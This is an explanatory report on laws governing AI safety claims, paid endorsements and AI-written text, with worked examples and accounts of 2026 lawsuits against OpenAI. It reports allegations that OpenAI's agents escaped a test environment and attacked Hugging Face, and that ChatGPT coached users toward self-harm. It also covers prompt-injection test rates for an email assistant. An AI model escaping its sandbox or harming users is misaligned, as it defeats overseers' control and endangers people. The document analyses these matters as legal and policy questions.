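Suppose extra security checks would cost a bank $1 million and prevent a $50 million loss if a threat is real. The checks are worth paying for if the threat has more than a 2% chance of being real. If the bank already put that chance at 10%, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.29, as in the earlier example of a firm that sells protection, would raise it only to about 12.5%. The bank should run the checks either way, so the warning is useful mainly for prompting someone to do this calculation. The institute advised businesses to install updates regularly, control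 access strictly and keep good logs. These measures are also cheap, and they would protect businesses from ordinary criminals even if Mythos Preview had been a disappointment.

School boards could buy metal detectors instead of Evolv's system. Experts told Louisville Public Media that Evolv's system cost at least five times as much, so the board needed to know how much better it was, and at which setting. The missing detection rates could have changed the board's decision, whereas an exact measure of Mythos Preview's abilities would probably not have changed whether Bessent and Powell held a meeting.

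Officials would need stronger evidence for a more expensive response, such as restricting which models banks may use. British regulators have not gone that far. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) report in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to strengthen their defences but did not want to regulate AI in the sector while the technology was changing so fast. The announcement thus greatly affected what British regulators discussed and told banks to do, but it had little effect on the rules.

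In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for stronger international coordination on testing the most advanced models before companies deploy them widely. Such tests could give officials an independent result on the day of an announcement instead of a week later.

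## What the law requires companies to disclose and prove

The FTC could act against Evolv because a US seller must have evidence for what it claims about a product. Companies also have a separate duty to reveal who paid for a message and, in the European Union, a newer duty to reveal that AI wrote it.

### Who paid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, but no US law requires a label on every paid message. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how that ban applies to reviewers and influencers. If a speaker has a material connection to the seller that the audience would not expect, it must be disclosed clearly. The FTC can pursue the seller, the speaker or an agency between them.

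The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so a line at the end of a long review is unlikely to be enough. Nobody has to disclose what the audience already knows, such as that the actors in a television commercial are paid. Under the FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising, an advertisement presented as an independent article can be deceptive even if every claim in it about the product is true.

The guides carry no fines. The FTC usually has to win or negotiate an order first, as it did with accessiBe, and can then seek up to $53,088 (the 2025 rate) each time the company breaks the order. A separate rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by customers who do not exist, including AI-written ones, and payment on condition that a review is positive. The FTC can seek the same amount for a first offence under this rule if the company knew, or should have known, that it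 was breaking it.

British and EU law ban undisclosed paid editorial content outright, so regulators there don't have to prove that a particular article misled anyone. But these bans protect consumers, so an article aimed at corporate security managers would normally fall under separate rules on misleading advertising to businesses. In the US, by contrast, the FTC has often acted for business customers, including accessiBe's.

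| Where | Rule on undisclosed payment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US, commercial | FTC Act, as the Endorsement Guides interpret it | Usually an order first, then $53,088 per violation |
| UK, commercial | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, commercial | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for cross-border cases |
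| EU, political | Regulation on political advertising, in force since October 2025 | 6% of annual income or turnover |
| California, paid posts in state and local campaigns | 2023 law, with fines added in 2026 | $5,000 per violation |
| US, paid posts in federal campaigns | None | None |

### Paid political posts

The last row of the table shows the largest gap. *The New York Times* found that no federal regulation requires influencers to disclose payment for political support (the article also ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*). The FTC exempts political messages, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has never acted on proposals to cover them. A marketing agency offered a Michigan TikTok creator money for videos about the cost of living and told her that "disclosure is not required". Majority Forward, the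 group behind the offer, said it had fully complied with the FEC's rules, which may well be true.

Some states have their own disclosure rules for influencers, but none of these rules applies to federal races. *The New York Times* counted four such states, while *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026) lists only California and Texas. Texas's campaign watchdog passed a rule in 2024 that requires creators to include a disclaimer when someone pays them for a political advertisement.

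California has required disclosure of paid political posts since 2023, but its watchdog could enforce the law only by seeking a court order, which might take months. On September 19, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130, which allows fines of up to $5,000. The law applies when a campaign committee pays for a post supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot measure (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*). A candidate for governor paid one lifestyle influencer $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post, which is five times the maximum fine.

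The California law probably would not cover the TikTok videos that SM4 offered to buy for Build American AI. Build American AI is a nonprofit rather than a campaign committee, and a video about the threat from Chinese AI need not mention a candidate. The EU's regulation on political advertising also covers paid messages designed to influence legislation, and it requires the label to name the sponsor and whoever controls the sponsor.

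TikTok's ban on paid political posts makes disclosure even harder. One influencer said he had agreed with a campaign to put the disclosure in the comments so that TikTok would not remove the video. In seven cases, *The New York Times* found such disclosures only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as possibly offensive.

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the FEC. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint that Campaign Legal Center filed on May 5, 2026, against American Mission and Think Big, the two affiliates of Leading the Future. Each had reported paying nearly all its money to a single company for a wide range of goods and services, and that company had been created shortly after the super PAC. Campaign Legal Center alleges that these companies exist to hide who was eventually paid.

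The super PACs' donors were already public, so the complaint is about where the money went. If an influencer's fee passed through an intermediary company, federal records would show the company's name but nothing about the influencer. California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors, and reporters used those disclosures to trace some of the influencer money there. A complaint from an outside group does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the FEC needs four votes to open an investigation.

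### Whether AI wrote the text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act is the main law on labelling AI-written news. If an organisation publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public "on matters of public interest", whoever used the AI system must disclose this clearly by the time a reader first sees the text. The duty applies to professional users of AI, not the companies that build it, and can cover publishers outside the EU if people in the EU read their text. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

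This duty, in Article 50(4), took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, left that date unchanged but postponed some other parts of the Act and gave the makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The main exception applies when the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is also an exception for certain uses in criminal investigations.) A newspaper therefore has no duty to tell readers that an article was written by AI if its editor read the article before printing it. Many of the undisclosed AI articles that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers might have been lawful in Europe.

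The exception is reasonable if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text, but less so if readers want to know who or what wrote it. The Act also does not say how careful the review must be. The Wire by Acutus stopped publishing before the duty began, but it shows where disputes could arise. A regulator would first have to find out who owned the site, and would then need its internal records to tell whether anyone had read the drafts or had only clicked through the software's corrections.

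Neither the United States nor Britain has a national equivalent. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The FTC has become more reluctant to treat AI writing as a problem in itself. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose software could write detailed customer reviews from a few words of instruction. It set the order aside in December 2025, partly because it thought it burdened AI innovation. A seller who posts fake reviews still breaks the FTC's 2024 rule, regardless of what software wrote them.

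### Evidence for the claim

A statement is deceptive under US law if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead. It looks at the overall impression, so leaving out a fact can be deceptive even when every sentence is accurate. The invented email assistant resisted 97% of single attempts, but a buyer who read that it "stops 97% of attacks" would probably want to know that 22% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts.

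A seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a duty lawyers call substantiation. It is no defence that the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. If the seller says that tests prove the claim, it must have tests that do so.

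Workado, for example, advertised that its AI-text detector, similar to those researchers used to measure AI-written news, was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the company had trained the detector only on academic writing, and that independent tests on general text put its accuracy at 53%, barely better than chance. Workado settled, and the order requires it to have evidence for any future accuracy claim.

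The law leaves room for vague praise such as "We take security seriously," which is too general to test. "Our most secure assistant yet" is probably a factual claim, because it compares the product with older ones. According to PPC Land, Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes the company's description of safety as "core to our mission" and a LinkedIn advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT. A court could check whether the protections were always on, but it would struggle to test whether safety is core to OpenAI's mission.

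Sellers also need evidence when they claim something is dangerous. In 2024 two companies, Restoro and Reimage, agreed to pay $26 million after the FTC alleged that they used fake virus warnings to sell computer repairs. The same principle would apply to a security vendor that invented an AI threat to sell protection. It would not normally apply to a campaign group that sells nothing, so a critic can publish a frightening statistic about AI without evidence, provided it does not defame anyone.

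### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

The closest precedent for a numerical safety claim about generative AI comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals had supplied it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.)

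Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law, concluded that the company's reported error rates were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had described its error rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and the settlement did not establish how often its software was wrong.

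The settlement runs for five years. If Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim. Pieces must also warn customers about harmful uses of its products and disclose financial ties to people who endorse the products.

The requirement to explain the measure matters because a rate of one in 100,000 could mean very different things. The numbers in these examples are invented.

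- *The definition of "severe".* If 1% of summaries contain a false statement and reviewers class one in a thousand of those as severe, the severe rate is one in 100,000. But 1,000 of every 100,000 summaries still contain a false statement.
- *The unit.* If the rate is per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, about one summary in 5,000 has a severe error. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would then see one every five days, instead of one every 100 days.
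- *The reviewers.* If they notice only half of the errors, the true rate is double the published one.

Supporting a rate this low also requires a very large sample. If testers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A company would have to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors before it could claim a rate below one in 100,000. If it checked 5,000 and found none, it could claim only a rate below 0.06%, which is 60 times the first limit.

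Even without access to the software, a hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who had checked them and what they counted as severe.

### Statements about catastrophic risk

Texas relied on a consumer law written long before generative AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

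SB 53 bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the state's attorney general sues.

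SB 53's wording covers developers who exaggerate danger as well as those who exaggerate safety, but not security firms or campaign groups that do the same. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about prompt injection in an email assistant would almost never count as a claim about catastrophic risk.

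SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of a voluntary system card get no such notice. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. This could matter a good deal, because often only an insider can tell that a statement is false.

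New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the act now has many of the same provisions, including the ban on misleading statements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
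| Oversight | Reports go to the state's emergency office; the attorney general sues | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general sues |

Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and the state checks their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to do so. One of the report's thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and the report discloses both moves.

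In February 2026 the Midas Project made a prominent early accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. A company bound by its own framework therefore has a reason to write it loosely.

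Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the year's best-known incident, the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, thinks this was a mistake. Several of the law's categories of reportable incident require death or injury.

### The lawsuits and inquiries of 2026

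California sued OpenAI anyway on November 16, in a state court in San Francisco. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53 does, although a court could find many violations.

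The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards for these tests and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before the attack. To prove this, the state will need records that outsiders normally can't see. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September.

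A complaint gives only one side, and an elected attorney general benefits from publicity too. The office announced the case in a press release titled *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). News coverage then changed the emphasis. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) described a lawsuit over AI models "going rogue", although the complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decisions. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) was closer to the complaint, as its summary included the allegedly deceptive safety claims.

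Other states have focused on ChatGPT's ordinary users. Florida was the first to sue. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. On October 14, eight more states filed separate cases under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

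Arkansas, one of the eight, is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total penalty could depend more on how a court counts violations than on the amount for each. If one misleading web page counts as one violation, the penalty is trivial for OpenAI, but if each user who relied on the page counts separately, 100,000 users would bring the penalty to $1 billion.

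The FTC is at an earlier stage. It began its inquiry in the summer, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew.

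On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency also sent such demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes to its models, and it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The warning is not an admission, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

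The FTC uses such demands to learn whether anyone broke the law, so none of this is a finding against either company. The agency can also drop an inquiry without explanation. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Trump administration's task force on advanced AI, so the choice of targets may reflect politics as well as evidence.

### One sponsored article under all three duties

Suppose the company behind the email assistant pays a technology blog $3,000 to publish an article headlined "The AI assistant hackers can't touch". The company's marketing agency drafts it with a chatbot and includes the 97% figure. The blog's editor, who takes responsibility for what the blog publishes, reads the draft and runs it without a label. Some readers are in the EU.

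| Version of the article | Who paid | AI text (EU only) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | Breach | No label needed, because an editor reviewed it | Breach |
| With "Advertisement" above the headline | Met | No label needed | Breach |
| With the label, a cautious headline, the test conditions and the 22% figure | Met | No label needed | Probably met |
| The same, but published automatically with no human review | Met | Label probably needed | Probably met |

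With the label in the second row, readers know whom to distrust, but the claim itself is unchanged. The company has evidence that 97% of single attempts in English failed with the filter on. It has no evidence that hackers can't touch the assistant, and its own tests contradict this. In the last row, the company could argue that an advertisement is not meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and no court has settled that question.

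SB 53 would not apply to any version of this example, because an email assistant leaking messages is not a catastrophic risk. A security vendor that paid for an article claiming that every AI assistant lets hackers in would have the same duties to disclose the payment and hold evidence for the claim. If a campaign group with nothing to sell paid for that article, American consumer law would probably not require it to do either.

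### Free speech, cost and silence

The US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, and it allows the government to require factual disclosures that prevent deception. It protects political speech and opinion much more strongly than advertising. PR about safety can be either kind of speech, because a company may be selling a product and arguing about public policy in the same paragraph.

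Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that these statements were commercial speech, which meant that a Californian could sue over them as false advertising. Nike settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. The ruling suggests that a California court could treat an AI company's safety announcement as advertising, even if it reads like a contribution to a debate.

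SB 53 is more vulnerable to legal challenge where it forces companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation, because it probably compelled them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish test results looks safer because they are facts, but an assessment of catastrophic risk includes a lot of opinion. The free speech objection is weakest against requirements to disclose payment. Even in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves.

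Compliance costs fall unevenly. Dustin Torreverde, a Californian creator, told Austin that a fine could force small creators to hire lawyers they can't afford. That is a fair objection to a complicated rule, but adding the words "this is an ad" costs nothing. Evidence can be expensive, though mostly for companies that make bold claims. If checking a medical summary takes two minutes and a reviewer costs $100 an hour, it costs $1 million to do the roughly 300,000 checks needed to support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 summaries. A small company that can't afford that can still claim fewer than one error in 1,000, which needs about 3,000 checks and costs $10,000.

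The more serious worry is that companies will say less. In the earlier example, a company announced safety with probability 0.95 if the claim was true and 0.80 if it was false, so an announcement raised a buyer's belief from 50% to only 54%. Suppose the threat of a lawsuit cuts these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.40. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.19 to about 2.1, and an announcement raises the buyer's belief to 68%. Buyers hear fewer announcements, but each is stronger evidence of safety. If the law instead deters honest and dishonest companies equally, halving both probabilities, the ratio stays at 1.19 and buyers hear fewer announcements that are no more informative than before.

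Which of these happens depends on whether companies with good evidence trust the courts to recognise it. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should help. Its duty to publish also stops a large developer from avoiding the risk by saying nothing, although the developer can still publish something vague. The EU's rules on political advertising show the danger of the other outcome. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements there in 2025 rather than comply, which removed labelled and honest messages along with the rest.
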